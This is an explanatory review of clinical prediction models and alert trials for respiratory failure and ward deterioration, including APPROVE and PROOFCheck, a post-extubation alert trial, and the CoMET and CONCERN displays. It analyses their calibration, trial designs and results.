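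Doctors' decisions affect the outcome label too. Some hospitals give NIV as a precaution after extubation to patients at high risk, such as those with chronic lung disease. The study's definition would count these patients as failures even if they never got worse. Some patients in the data, which run to June 2022, were also weaned while the earlier dashboard was in use, so the new model may have learned partly from decisions that the old model influenced.

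### What the percentages on the screen mean

Failures were rare, so Chen and colleagues added artificial ones to the training data with a technique called SMOTE. It takes a real failed case, finds other failed cases with similar measurements, and creates new cases with values in between. Developers usually add cases until the two outcomes are equally common. This gives the rare outcome more weight in training, but it also makes the model overestimate the risk of failure. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would predict a risk of about 50% for a patient whose real risk is 7%.

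Oversampling can therefore spoil a model's calibration without lowering its AUROC. Chen and colleagues report no calibration results, but their two cut-offs allow a rough check. If the model were well calibrated, between 15% and 35% of patients with a predicted chance of success between 65% and 85% would fail. In the reconstruction, 37 of the 307 such patients failed (12%). The model seems to overestimate risk in this group, as expected after oversampling, though by much less than the simple calculation suggests.

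This matters because doctors would see the percentages. The team has built a web prototype that labels a chance of success as high if it is 50% or more. In one demonstration, a 66-year-old man's estimated chance was 35.1%. When the researchers entered better oxygen, pressure and breathing values, it rose to 72.5%, which the prototype labelled high. Under the 85% cut-off used for the published accuracy figures, 72.5% would count as a predicted failure. Taken at face value, it also means a 27.5% risk of failure, nearly four times the average. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the 50% cut-off.

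The two earlier dashboards also used SMOTE, which could distort the trend that staff are supposed to watch. Only 19% of patients switched to support mode successfully within 8 hours, so oversampling would add successes and raise the 8-hour model's probabilities. By 120 hours, 77% had switched successfully, so oversampling would add failures and lower the 120-hour model's probabilities. A patient's curve could therefore look flatter than their real progress.

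Chen and colleagues have not reported using the Stage-3 model on current patients, and they describe the prototype as a basis for future prospective evaluation. Testing it silently would be simple, since its inputs are already in the hospital's records. Such a test would show whether the accuracy holds for patients treated after 2022 and whether the percentages can be trusted.

### High risk among "low-risk" patients

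Other groups are also trying to identify high-risk patients among those who pass the usual tests. At the annual meeting of the American College of Chest Physicians (CHEST) in October 2026, Jeril Lasington, a medical resident, presented a model that rated 18.7% of ventilated adults as high risk for extubation failure even though they met traditional low-risk criteria. *Machine learning deems low-risk extubation failure as high in 18.7%* (Hornick, 2026), a report on the medical news site Healio, does not make clear whether the percentage is of all extubated patients or only of those whom the traditional criteria rated low risk.

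In either case, 18.7% is the share of patients the model relabelled, and a developer can raise or lower it by moving the cut-off. The new label is useful only if extubation failed more often in those patients than in the rest. Suppose that 1,000 patients meet the low-risk criteria, extubation fails in 70 of them, and the model relabels 187. If extubation fails in 13 of the 187, their failure rate is 7%, the same as everyone else's, and the label is worthless. If it fails in 37, their rate is 20%, against 4% in the remaining 813, and the model has found a higher-risk group that the usual criteria miss.

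Researchers would need to make this comparison in patients whose data they had not used to build the model, preferably at another hospital. The earlier Canadian WAVE study gives some reason for caution, because a high score added little when clinicians were not already worried about the patient.

If the relabelled patients did fail more often, a randomized trial could test whether warning doctors about them helps. Its designers would have to decide how doctors should respond to the warning. Delaying extubation by a day would keep many patients on the ventilator unnecessarily, while giving extra breathing support after extubation would let the tube come out on time.

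## Tying an alert to an action: the PROOFCheck and post-extubation alert trials

An alert can help a patient only by changing what staff do. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 patients who would otherwise need a ventilator. If the alert prompts staff to give a treatment that prevents the need for a ventilator in a fifth of them, 20 patients benefit. If no treatment works, or if staff would have given the same treatment without the alert, nobody benefits from the alert, however accurate the model is.

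Two American trials specified in advance how staff should respond to an alert, unlike the CoMET trial in Virginia, which displayed risk scores without requiring staff to do anything. In the PROOFCheck trial, an alert led clinicians to a checklist of preventive care. In the other trial, an alert called a respiratory therapist to a patient who had recently come off the ventilator.

### The model behind PROOFCheck

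PROOFCheck's alerts came from APPROVE (Accurate Prediction of Prolonged Ventilation), a model that estimates the risk that a hospital patient will die or need a ventilator for at least 48 hours. Dziadzko, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Multicenter derivation and validation of an early warning score*, explain that the hospitals' records showed who was on a ventilator but not why. Most intubations were short, often for surgery, and the 48-hour rule removes most of these routine cases. In the 2013 data, 33% of patients ventilated for 48 hours or more died in hospital, compared with 1.4% of those ventilated for less time.

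The data came from 68,775 admissions in 2013 to two hospitals in the Bronx and two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota. The researchers built the model on a random half of these admissions. They took each patient's latest measurements at random moments in the stay and labelled each moment by whether death or long ventilation followed within 48 hours. The model is a random forest of 200 decision trees. It combines the predictions of the trees, each of which is built from a random subset of the patients and measurements.

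In the other half of the data, APPROVE had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and 0.74 for the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), two bedside scores that assign points for abnormal vital signs. With a cut-off of 0.25, APPROVE detected 63% of events with a PPV of 21%. At cut-offs that gave them a similar PPV, MEWS and NEWS each detected 16%.

Much of this advantage came from predicting deaths. APPROVE's AUROC was 0.91 for death alone but 0.79 for long ventilation alone, where it was not significantly better than the simple scores. This difference affects how clinicians should respond to an alert, because a patient dying of an incurable illness may need a conversation about the goals of treatment more than a plan to protect the lungs.

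### The live test in 2017

From mid-January to the end of March 2017, the researchers ran APPROVE on current patients at a fifth hospital, Wakefield Hospital in the Bronx. The system calculated a score every four hours for each of 2,258 admissions. At cut-offs with similar sensitivity, APPROVE raised far fewer false alarms than the simple scores.

| Score and cut-off | Sensitivity | PPV | False-positive rate | Flagged patients per true event |
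|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVE above 0.25 | 64% | 16% | 5% | About 6 |
| MEWS above 4 | 67% | 7% | 14% | About 14 |
| NEWS above 4 | 67% | 4% | 25% | About 25 |

The last column is 1 divided by the PPV. Over the 74-day test, these rates amount to about two newly flagged patients a day with APPROVE, four to five with MEWS and eight with NEWS.

APPROVE's real workload may have been somewhat higher. Its PPV implies about 144 flagged patients, but Dziadzko and colleagues report that 188 patients had at least one score above 0.25. If all 188 count as flagged, the PPV is about 12%, or eight flagged patients per event. They do not explain the gap, but some patients may have crossed the cut-off only after they were already on a ventilator.

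The test included only 35 events, so the sensitivity of 64% could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 79%. The AUROCs were 0.90 for APPROVE, 0.79 for MEWS and 0.77 for NEWS, and the researchers report that the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.57 and 0.76). Those *p*-values look too high. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, treating the scores as independent, gives about 0.07 and 0.02, so APPROVE probably ranked patients better than MEWS and NEWS.

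A larger limitation is that the researchers excluded 33 other patients who died or went on a ventilator in the emergency department before the system had calculated any score. This was reasonable, since no ward alert could have helped them, but they made up nearly half of all the events at the hospital. When they are included, APPROVE flagged only about a third of the patients who died or needed long ventilation.

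Clinicians could not see the scores, but they received an alert when a ward patient's score rose above 0.25, so the test was also not silent. As with Vent.io, an alert that changes treatment can make the model look more or less accurate than it is. Dziadzko and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have influenced decisions to intubate.

The warnings often came early enough to act on. The median time from the first score above 0.25 to death or long ventilation was 69 hours in the 2017 data and 27 hours in the 2013 data. However, the researchers counted an alert as correct if the event happened at any later point in the hospital stay, even if the patient died a week after the alert. The median warning before intubation was shorter, between 7 and 33 hours in 2017 depending on the cut-off.

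Nearly nine in ten patients whose score exceeded 0.25 first crossed that level outside intensive care, and only 28% of those patients later moved to an ICU. APPROVE is therefore mainly a tool for general wards. ICU staff would probably learn less from the same alert, because nurses there already watch each patient closely and many patients are already on a ventilator.

### What the alert asked clinicians to do

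Gong, Schenk and colleagues (2016) set out the protocol for the PROOFCheck trial in *Early intervention of patients at risk for acute respiratory failure*. They argued that hospitals often fail both to notice that a patient is getting worse and to give care already known to help. In one study they cited, 62% of ward patients who moved to intensive care had serious abnormalities 8 to 48 hours beforehand that staff missed or did not act on. In another, patients in a single ICU received a median of 56.5% of the recommended care for which they were eligible.

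The intervention had three parts. In the months before a hospital switched over, local leaders taught staff how respiratory failure develops and what the alerts meant. Clinicians then received an alert when APPROVE rated a patient as high risk. The alert directed them to PROOFCheck (the Prevention of Organ Failure Checklist) in the patient's electronic record.

A panel of specialists was to choose the checklist items, with more than 70% of the panel agreeing on each one. Judging by the planned data collection, the items would cover prompt antibiotics, fewer unnecessary blood transfusions, smaller breaths from the ventilator to avoid injuring the lungs, limited sedation, prevention of blood clots, and discussion of the patient's wishes. The system would produce the checklist, which clinicians could ignore, at most once a day for two days to limit alert fatigue.

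This kind of response suits a model with a low PPV. Five of every six patients that APPROVE flagged in 2017 did not have the event, but care that guidelines already recommend would do most of them little harm. The main drawback is the staff time it takes.

Intubation also triggered the checklist, with no prediction needed from the model, because any newly intubated patient might stay on the ventilator for a long time.

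### How a stepped-wedge trial works

The trial involved six hospitals: three in the Bronx, two in Minnesota and one in Florida. All began with usual care and switched to the intervention one after another, in random order, over 11 three-month periods. The participating units in a hospital switched together. During usual care, the system still calculated APPROVE scores and generated checklists but hid them from clinicians, so the researchers could identify high-risk patients the same way before and after the switch.

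The staggered start lets researchers separate the intervention's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, which the before-and-after studies in Taiwan could not do. Suppose three hospitals start the intervention in different periods. The death rate among high-risk patients is falling by 1 percentage point per period at every hospital, and the intervention lowers it by 1 more point. The table shows the percentage who die, with intervention periods in bold.

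| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 15 | **13** | **12** | **11** |
| Hospital B | 15 | 14 | **12** | **11** |
| Hospital C | 15 | 14 | 13 | **11** |

The average rate is 14.3% in the usual-care periods and 11.7% in the intervention periods, which suggests a benefit of 2.7 points. Most of that difference comes from the general decline in rates, because the intervention periods come later. Comparing hospitals within the same period gives the correct estimate of 1 point, since in period 2 the rate is 13% at hospital A and 14% at the other two.

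The design also makes hospitals more willing to take part, because every hospital eventually gets the intervention and none has to give it up. But the analysis must model the trend over time correctly. If deaths fall faster in some hospitals than in others for reasons unrelated to the intervention, the estimate can be wrong, and with only six hospitals, chance differences between them matter a good deal. Doctors who work at more than one of the Bronx hospitals could also bring new habits to a hospital that has not yet started the intervention.

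The primary outcome was death in hospital. Secondary outcomes included organ failure over seven days, length of stay, and ventilator-free days, which count how many of the first 28 days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. Hospital mortality is clear and easy to record, but the intervention could change it without changing the quality of care. For example, if an alert prompts a conversation in which a dying patient chooses to go home with hospice care, the hospital records one fewer death. The researchers planned to track such choices through palliative care referrals and orders that limit treatment.

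### A completed trial with no published results

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prevention of Severe Acute Respiratory Failure in Patients With PROOFCheck*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the trial as completed with 34,040 participants and shows no results. The participants came from across the hospitals, not only from intensive care. PlainTrial's page of the same title dates the trial from August 2015 to September 2018. The lead investigator's curriculum vitae, Gong (2023), shows that the grant of about $3.9 million ended in August 2021. As of late 2026, the team did not appear to have published the results.

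This leaves a serious gap in the evidence. The largest of the six comparative studies that Gupta and colleagues found had 2,536 patients, and PROOFCheck would be more than 13 times as large. A clear result in either direction would outweigh most of the published evidence on respiratory alerts. Researchers and journals are less likely to publish trials that find no benefit, so the published trials may make such tools look better than they are. But the missing results are not evidence of failure, because the Covid-19 pandemic, during which Gong led the critical care response at the Bronx hospitals, could have delayed the analysis.

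The trial's assumptions suggest that a benefit would have been hard to detect. Gong and colleagues planned for 7,778 patients and assumed that two in three high-risk patients would die or need long ventilation. APPROVE's PPV was about 20%. If the checklist prevented one event in ten, it would prevent about 67 events among 1,000 flagged patients at the assumed PPV, but only about 16 at the PPV measured in 2017. The newly intubated patients would raise the average event rate. The trial also had more than four times as many participants as planned, and the registry does not explain the increase.

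*How a Learning Health System Can Save Lives*, an article by Carr in the sponsor's magazine, reports that APPROVE and PROOFCheck were both in use at Montefiore, the health system that runs the Bronx hospitals, but gives no trial result. Their continued use is weak evidence of benefit, because every hospital in a stepped-wedge trial has the intervention by the end.

### An alert after extubation

The second trial does have published results. Kaur, Vines and colleagues randomized 234 patients at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago between March 2020 and September 2021, and reported the results in *Identification and Prevention of Extubation Failure in Adults* (2022). All the patients had been on a ventilator for more than 24 hours and were about to have a planned extubation.

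In the control group, a respiratory therapist was to assess every patient within two hours of extubation. The therapist used a scoring tool to decide whether the patient needed treatment, such as high-flow oxygen or help clearing mucus. In the alert group, therapists used the same tool and treatment protocols, but only for patients whose monitor set off an alert.

The alert used the Integrated Pulmonary Index, which combines breathing rate, heart rate, oxygen saturation and exhaled carbon dioxide into a number from 1 to 10. The index uses fuzzy logic, in which a measurement can count as partly normal and partly abnormal. The system paged a therapist if the index fell by 1 point within an hour of extubation, or if it was 4 or lower. The system used fixed rules rather than machine learning, so the trial is evidence about linking an alert to care, but not about how well a trained model works.

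| Outcome | Assessment for everyone (85 patients) | Assessment after an alert (116 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Reintubated within 72 hours | 14 (16.5%) | 11 (9.5%) |
| Reintubated within 7 days | 17 (20.0%) | 17 (14.7%) |
| Died in hospital | 11 (12.9%) | 11 (9.5%) |
| Therapist time on assessment, mean | 32.7 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| Therapist time on treatment, mean | 39.8 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

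The alert group had fewer reintubations within 72 hours, but the difference of 7 percentage points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with the alert to 16.6 points better. Kaur and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 70% fall in reintubations, which is far more than most interventions achieve, so it was too small to detect a moderate benefit.

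The clearest difference was in workload, with therapists spending about 41 fewer minutes per patient in the alert group. These times were estimated from patients' charts and standard treatment durations, not directly observed, so they may leave out some of the work of responding to false alerts, which occurred when the carbon dioxide sensor slipped or a patient breathed through the mouth. The paper does not report the number of alerts, but if an assessment took equally long in both groups, about 43% of patients in the alert group had an assessment.

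### The patients left out of the comparison

The trial originally assigned 117 patients to each group. The researchers dropped one from the alert group because monitoring started late. They dropped 32 from the control group because therapists did not assess them during a surge of Covid-19 patients. Eleven of these 32 (34%) needed reintubation within 72 hours.

Adding them back changes the reintubation rates to 25 of 117 (21.4%) in the control group and 11 of 116 (9.5%) in the alert group, a statistically significant difference of about 12 percentage points. The researchers rejected this intention-to-treat analysis, although such an analysis is normally the fairest comparison, because it would mostly compare the alert with a service that had partly broken down.

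Their own analysis is not fully fair either. They removed control patients affected by the surge but kept alert-group patients from the same months. A patient who set off no alert needed no assessment, so a shortage of therapists would not necessarily have broken the protocol. The remaining controls may have been treated in calmer conditions, which would make the alert look less effective. A better check would compare only patients treated outside the surge in both groups.

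Kaur and colleagues also compared the 85 controls who were assessed with the 32 who were not. They suggest that therapist care explains why fewer of the assessed patients were reintubated (16.5% against 34.4%). The timing casts doubt on this explanation, because a quarter of the unassessed patients who were reintubated had the tube replaced within about an hour of extubation. The assessment was due within two hours, so some patients may have missed it because their extubation had already failed.

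Monitoring for the alert was meant to last up to 72 hours, but its median duration was 9.6 hours. The median time from extubation to reintubation in that group was 28 hours, so monitoring had probably ended well before many of the patients who failed extubation got worse.

### Does the linked treatment work?

Breathing support after extubation seems to help some patients and not others. Kaur and colleagues cite trials in which high-flow oxygen or NIV reduced reintubation among high-risk patients. They also cite a trial that gave such support by protocol to patients in general. Those patients received a median of 16 hours of support, compared with zero under usual care, but 15.9% of them needed reintubation, compared with 13.3% of the usual-care group.

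If a treatment helps only high-risk patients, a prediction can be valuable because staff can use it to decide who gets the treatment. If the treatment helps everyone about equally and does little harm, staff could give it to everyone without a model. If it helps nobody, choosing patients with a better model will not make it effective.

### Separating the prediction from the care

The Chicago trial comes closer to isolating the value of an alert, because both groups had the same assessment tool and treatments but differed in how staff chose whom to assess. Any effect could still come partly from the extra monitoring, since a nurse can notice a worrying carbon dioxide reading without an alert. The trial also cannot show whether the therapists' care helped, because the design did not plan a group without that care.

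PROOFCheck tested education, alerts and a checklist together, so a fall in deaths would not show which part was responsible. The researchers planned to analyze newly intubated patients separately from those flagged by APPROVE, which would help somewhat because a benefit among the intubated patients could not come from the prediction. But the two groups differ in so many ways that a larger benefit in one would not show how much the model contributed.

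A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning wards to four groups. Every ward would receive the same education and run both APPROVE and NEWS in the background, so that researchers could compare the same kinds of high-risk patient. The cut-offs would flag equal numbers of patients to keep the workload the same. The death rates below are invented.

| Group | Deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients |
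|---|---|
| Usual care | 150 |
| APPROVE alert, no checklist | 150 |
| Checklist triggered by NEWS | 130 |
| Checklist triggered by APPROVE | 120 |

A trial with only the first and last groups would show only that the whole package prevents 30 deaths. The full comparison shows that the alert alone prevents none, that a simple score with the checklist would prevent 20, and that using APPROVE to improve patient selection prevents another 10.

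A trial can test care without using a prediction model. *Organizational factors associated with adherence to low tidal volume ventilation* describes CHECKLIST-ICU, a Brazilian trial that randomized ICUs to usual care or to a daily checklist with reminders. The trial did not use a risk score to select patients.

The obstacle is the number of patients a trial would need. By the standard formula used earlier for Extubation Advisor, detecting the fall from 150 to 120 deaths would take about 2,000 patients per group. Detecting the fall from 130 to 120, the part due to the model itself, would take about 17,000 per group, and more once the analysis allowed for patients on the same ward having similar outcomes. Researchers could first test whether the alert changes care, which takes far fewer patients. For example, detecting a rise from 56% to 66% in the share of eligible patients who receive a particular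 treatment would take about 370 patients per group, before allowing for similarities within wards.

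## The CoMET trial in Virginia: accurate predictions, no change in outcomes

CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories) shows hospital staff a regularly updated risk score for each patient. Unlike PROOFCheck and the post-extubation alert, it does not specify what staff must do when the risk rises. Researchers at the University of Virginia began with models that predict urgent intubation in intensive care. They later tested the display on hospital wards in a randomized trial, published in February 2026. The scores predicted deterioration moderately well in the trial's patients, but the display did not improve outcomes.

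### Signals from the bedside monitor

*Signatures of Subacute Potentially Catastrophic Illness in the ICU* (2016) describes models built from 9,232 admissions to the university's neonatal, surgical and medical ICUs. Clinicians read charts and found 1,206 episodes of urgent intubation, sepsis or heavy bleeding. The models predicted these up to 24 hours ahead with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.88. In adults, respiratory failure had a distinct pattern that was similar across ICUs. The pattern for sepsis was weaker and less consistent.

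Reading charts is slow, but it gives more accurate labels than an automatic search. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (Moorman, 2022) gives an example in which 100 of 10,000 patients have an event. If a search finds 70% of the events and 70% of its finds are correct, it returns 70 real cases and 30 false ones, and the 30 real cases it misses are labeled as having no event.

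The adult intubation models use only data that the bedside monitor records continuously. Every 15 minutes, they calculate the average and variability of heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure over the last half hour, and how closely these signals moved together. They also analyze the gaps between heartbeats, including their sample entropy, which is low when the same short patterns recur. Logistic regression turns these inputs into a probability of emergency intubation within 4, 6 or 24 hours, depending on the model. Dividing that by the average patient's probability gives a relative risk, so a score of 3 means three times the average.

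Moorman prefers these inputs because they reflect the patient's condition more than what staff suspect. They still depend partly on staff; for example, giving a patient more oxygen raises their blood oxygen saturation.

### External validation in San Francisco

In *External validation of a novel signature of illness in continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, Callcut, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran three of the Virginia intubation models, without retraining, on stored data from 9,828 ICU admissions at the University of California San Francisco. Two clinicians reviewed each possible case, and the final count was 240 emergency intubations. The AUROC was about 0.75 for intubations within 24 hours and about 0.78 for those within 4 hours.

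The average estimated risk doubled over the 12 to 24 hours before intubation, from 1.5 to more than 3 times the average. However, it did not become significantly higher than the same patients' risk 12 hours earlier until about 5 hours before intubation. Five hours is enough time to prepare for a safer intubation, and perhaps to try high-flow oxygen or NIV first, but Pearce's panel wanted 12 to 24 hours.

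The models were mostly well calibrated, except in the tenth of measurements with the highest predicted risk. There, the models estimated a risk 30 to 40 times the average, but the real risk was 3 to 4 times the average. Staff would be most likely to act on the patients in this group. Callcut and colleagues suggest capping the estimates before showing them to clinicians.

The preprint of this study, *External validation of a novel digital signature in continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, discloses that two of its authors, Moorman and Matthew Clark, were officers and stockholders of Advanced Medical Predictive Devices, Diagnostics, and Displays, which supplied the CoMET software for the study. Both were also investigators in the later randomized trial.

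### What the display shows

*Principles for Real-World Implementation of Bedside Predictive Analytics Monitoring* describes how two hospitals used CoMET. A large wall monitor plots each patient as a comet-shaped icon, with respiratory risk on one axis and cardiovascular risk on the other. The scores run from 1 to 5 times the average risk, and a comet grows larger and darker as the risk rises. Staff can also open the display on other devices and select a patient to see how the score has changed.

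The first version, installed in 2015, named its axes after specific events, such as intubation and bleeding. This confused staff when a patient at high risk of intubation had trouble breathing but never needed intubation. The developers renamed the axes to refer to instability, and clinicians liked the change. A nurse who sees "respiratory instability" can look for a cause, such as a plug of mucus in the airway. The new names also make the score harder to prove wrong, because almost any sick patient is unstable in some sense.

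### An earlier test in a surgical and trauma ICU

*Impact of predictive analytics based on continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* (2019) was an early test of whether the display helped patients. The hospital installed it in the surgical and trauma ICU but not in the medical ICU. Researchers used the records of 4,275 patients to compare outcomes in the seven months before and after installation.

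Septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, fell by half in the unit with the display and by 10% in the other. Emergency intubation, bleeding and death did not change significantly. The second unit served as a comparison, which the before-and-after studies in Taiwan lacked. But a significant fall in one unit and a non-significant fall in the other do not by themselves show that the two changes differed.

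It is also odd that septic shock fell and emergency intubation did not, because the 2016 models were worse at recognizing sepsis than respiratory failure. The display may have made staff more attentive in general, or something else may have changed in the surgical unit. Measuring four outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one will improve by chance.

A later study in a children's ICU was also inconclusive. Spaeder, Lee and colleagues reported in *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* that cardiac arrests fell, but the change was not statistically significant. Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, which now makes CoMET, gives the university free access to the software.

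### New models for the wards

Ward patients deteriorate less often than ICU patients and for more varied reasons, so the Virginia group trained separate models for them. *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration* reports on 8,105 ward admissions, 7% of which involved a transfer to intensive care or an unexpected death. Heart-monitor signals alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, about the same as laboratory results alone.

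The version used in the randomized trial combined heart-monitor signals with laboratory results and the vital signs that nurses enter, so it depended more on staff decisions than the original models did.

### The randomized trial

*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for the trial, which covered 85 beds for cardiology and cardiac surgery patients at the University of Virginia's hospital. The researchers divided the rooms into 14 clusters of about six beds each and randomly chose every two months which clusters would have the display. Staff could not see the scores of patients in the other beds.

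For patients in display beds, the monitors updated the scores every 15 minutes, and the system copied them into the patient's record every hour. If a score rose by 2 or more within 3 hours, a guideline suggested that the nurse assess the patient and consider calling a doctor or nurse practitioner. The researchers expected each nurse to see such a rise about once every three shifts. Nobody had to respond, but to draw attention to the display, the team held more than 50 teaching sessions for over 120 clinicians before the trial and planned for research coordinators to bring up the scores on rounds.

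The primary outcome was the number of hours without a deterioration event in the 21 days after admission, with a maximum of 504. The events were death, cardiac arrest, emergency intubation, emergency surgery and emergency transfer to intensive care. A patient who went home without an event scored 504, one who died scored 0, and one who had an emergency transfer to intensive care in hour 26 scored 25.

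Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. Across 10,422 hospital visits, they found no difference in the primary outcome between the groups and concluded that the display did not improve patient outcomes.

Among patients who had an event, those in display beds had more event-free hours beforehand, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have been weak evidence, because if the display prevented some events, the patients who still had one would not be comparable with those who had one in the other group.

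Patients whose scores rose sharply stayed in hospital twice as long as the others (6.8 days versus 3.4). These patients were probably sicker, although a longer stay also gives a score more time to rise.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because most patients on such a ward never deteriorate. If 6% of patients had an event, after an average of 100 hours, the group would average about 480 event-free hours out of 504, and preventing one event in five would raise that average by only about 5 hours. By a rough calculation that treats the outcome as yes or no, a trial of this size would have about a three in four chance of detecting that benefit, and about a one in four chance of detecting a benefit half as large. Both chances are lower once the analysis accounts for similarities between patients in the same cluster.

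### The patients who changed beds

According to the protocol, a room's assignment would not influence where patients went. But clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of display beds, and sicker patients tended to move into them. Each patient's follow-up ended when they moved, so that nobody would count in both groups.

The researchers had expected to lose 11% of patients in this way or when a room changed groups, and had enlarged the trial to compensate. A larger sample makes up for patients lost at random, but not for losing those most likely to deteriorate. About 1,150 patients moved, which is probably more than the number who deteriorated in the whole trial.

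An invented example with 1,000 patients in each group shows how such moves could hide a benefit.

| | Usual-care beds | Display beds |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate without the display | 60 | 60 |
| Saved from deteriorating by the display | 0 | 20 |
| Moved to a display bed before deteriorating | 20 | 0 |
| Deteriorations the trial counts | 40 | 40 |

In this deliberately extreme example, the display prevents a third of deteriorations in its own group, but the trial finds no difference because staff have moved 20 of the sickest patients out of the comparison. Such moves could have biased CoMET against the display, which makes the trial's null result less certain than its size suggests, but they are not evidence that the display helped.

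The same doctors and nurses also treated both groups, so anything they learned from the scores could help patients in either. Anyone in the hallway could see which beds had the display. Clusters of six beds on the same ward do little to prevent this contamination, and beds could switch groups every two months.

### Accurate in the same trial

*Prospective validation of clinical deterioration predictive models* (Keim-Malpass, Moorman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, assesses the scores' accuracy in patients from this trial. It describes the same 10,422 visits but analyzes only the 5,184 without the display, during which the system calculated scores but hid them from staff. This amounts to a silent-mode test inside a randomized trial, and it provides a comparison group with hidden scores, which the published plan for monitoring Vent.io lacks.

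In 311 (6%) of the 5,184 visits, the patient deteriorated and went to intensive care, mainly because of respiratory distress. The AUROC was between 0.725 and 0.737, and the predicted risks were well calibrated. Scores rose in the hours before patients deteriorated. The developers had built the models five years before the trial began, so the models had remained accurate despite their age and the Covid-19 pandemic.

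An AUROC of about 0.73 is moderate. Keim-Malpass and colleagues also calculated that an alert based on the size and duration of a rise would have had a PPV more than ten times the event rate, but the event rate is low. If patients stayed about four days on average, 311 events would be about 1.5 per 100 patient-days. A PPV ten times that rate would be 15%, or nearly six false alerts for each correct one.

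The accuracy paper came out 20 months before the trial's main result, and at least one news item mislabelled its analysis as a randomized controlled trial. A reader of that item, *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition* from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, could easily have concluded that a trial had shown the tool to work. The item also reported that the tool was particularly accurate for respiratory decline, possibly a misreading of the finding that respiratory distress was the main reason for the transfers.

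In this trial, CoMET's predictions were accurate in live use, but displaying them did not improve patients' outcomes. A hospital that had tested CoMET only in silent mode would have had good reason to think it was ready for use.

### Other passive displays

Outcomes may not have changed because nobody had to act on the scores. *Principles for Real-World Implementation of Bedside Predictive Analytics Monitoring* reports that clinicians at two hospitals were often unsure what to do when a score rose. The units then adopted response rules to suit their patients. When a score rose in one ICU, staff gave treatments that a doctor had already approved for use as needed, or paged the doctor on call. On one ward, staff responded to the same rise by calling the rapid response team.

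But a display can apparently help without requiring a response. In an earlier trial by Moorman's group, with more than 3,000 very low birth weight infants, a display showed each infant's risk of sepsis, based on changes in the heartbeat. The trial used no alerts, thresholds or required actions. Moorman reports that deaths fell by more than 20%.

That display pointed to a single illness with a standard treatment, antibiotics, which work better when given early. A rising CoMET score has many possible causes, so ward staff may have needed a clear idea of what was wrong more than an instruction to act.

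CONCERN, an early warning score for general deterioration, was also passive. It estimates risk partly from how often nurses check a patient and what they write, because worried nurses tend to record more. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomized 74 units, including 21 ICUs, at four American hospitals. In half the units, doctors and nurses saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. The hospitals did not change their rules for responding to deterioration.

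The final results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The American Medical Informatics Association summarizes them as a 35.6% lower risk of death, a hospital stay more than half a day shorter and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. The trial included 60,893 hospital stays, nearly six times as many as CoMET. It also randomized whole units, which keeps the staff of the two groups more separate. If patients moved between units, the analysis still included them and assigned any event to the unit where they had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

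The preprint reports 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the CONCERN score and 265 in 27,869 without it, but it counts a death only if it was the patient's first adverse event. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later would not be counted among the deaths. Unplanned ICU transfers were 24.9% more likely with CONCERN, so uncounted deaths after transfer could explain part of the apparent reduction in deaths.

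If earlier transfers saved lives, CoMET's primary outcome was poorly suited to detecting it. Suppose a CoMET score prompts staff to move a patient to intensive care at hour 20 instead of hour 30, and the patient recovers without a breathing tube. The trial would record ten fewer event-free hours and count this as a worse outcome. This cannot explain the whole result, since the researchers also compared deaths within 21 days and still concluded that the display had not improved outcomes. But deaths on a ward like this are probably too rare for a trial of this size to detect a moderate change.

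### What the staff already knew

The bed moves suggest that staff often knew who was at risk without CoMET. Staff could not see the scores of patients in usual-care beds, yet they tended to move the sicker ones to beds with the display. For those patients, a high score would have confirmed a worry that staff already had.

The researchers could test this explanation using the times of the first blood culture, lactate test and call to the rapid response team, which they planned to collect under the protocol. In beds without the display, comparing these times with the scores would show how often a score rose before staff first reacted. If staff usually reacted first, the score had little to add. If the score usually rose first, comparing beds with and without the display would show whether staff reacted sooner when they could see it.

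However, the person who can change the treatment does not always know what a nurse has noticed. *Principles for Real-World Implementation* describes a nurse who had noticed worrying changes in a patient's breathing, although the vital signs had hardly changed. The respiratory score had risen to 5, which gave the nurse more confidence to call a doctor, and an X-ray revealed pneumonia. This is one favourable case, chosen by people promoting the tool. CONCERN similarly shows the whole team a worry that might otherwise stay in the nurse's notes. Its results suggest that a score can help even when someone at the bedside already suspects a problem.

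### A ward instead of an ICU

The setting may also have affected the result, but the direction is unclear. As with APPROVE, ward nurses should learn more from a warning than ICU nurses do, so CoMET should have had a better chance of helping on a ward than in intensive care. This ward may have been an exception because it included intermediate care beds, and many of its patients were probably already on heart monitors with their own alarms.

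The trial does not show whether CoMET would help in an ICU, where patients need urgent intubation more often and staff can start NIV or intubate without first arranging a transfer. The only evidence on adults in intensive care comes from the nonrandomized study in the surgical and trauma unit, which found no significant change in emergency intubations. The ward trial also used models trained to predict ICU transfer or unexpected death, not the intubation models with which the project began.
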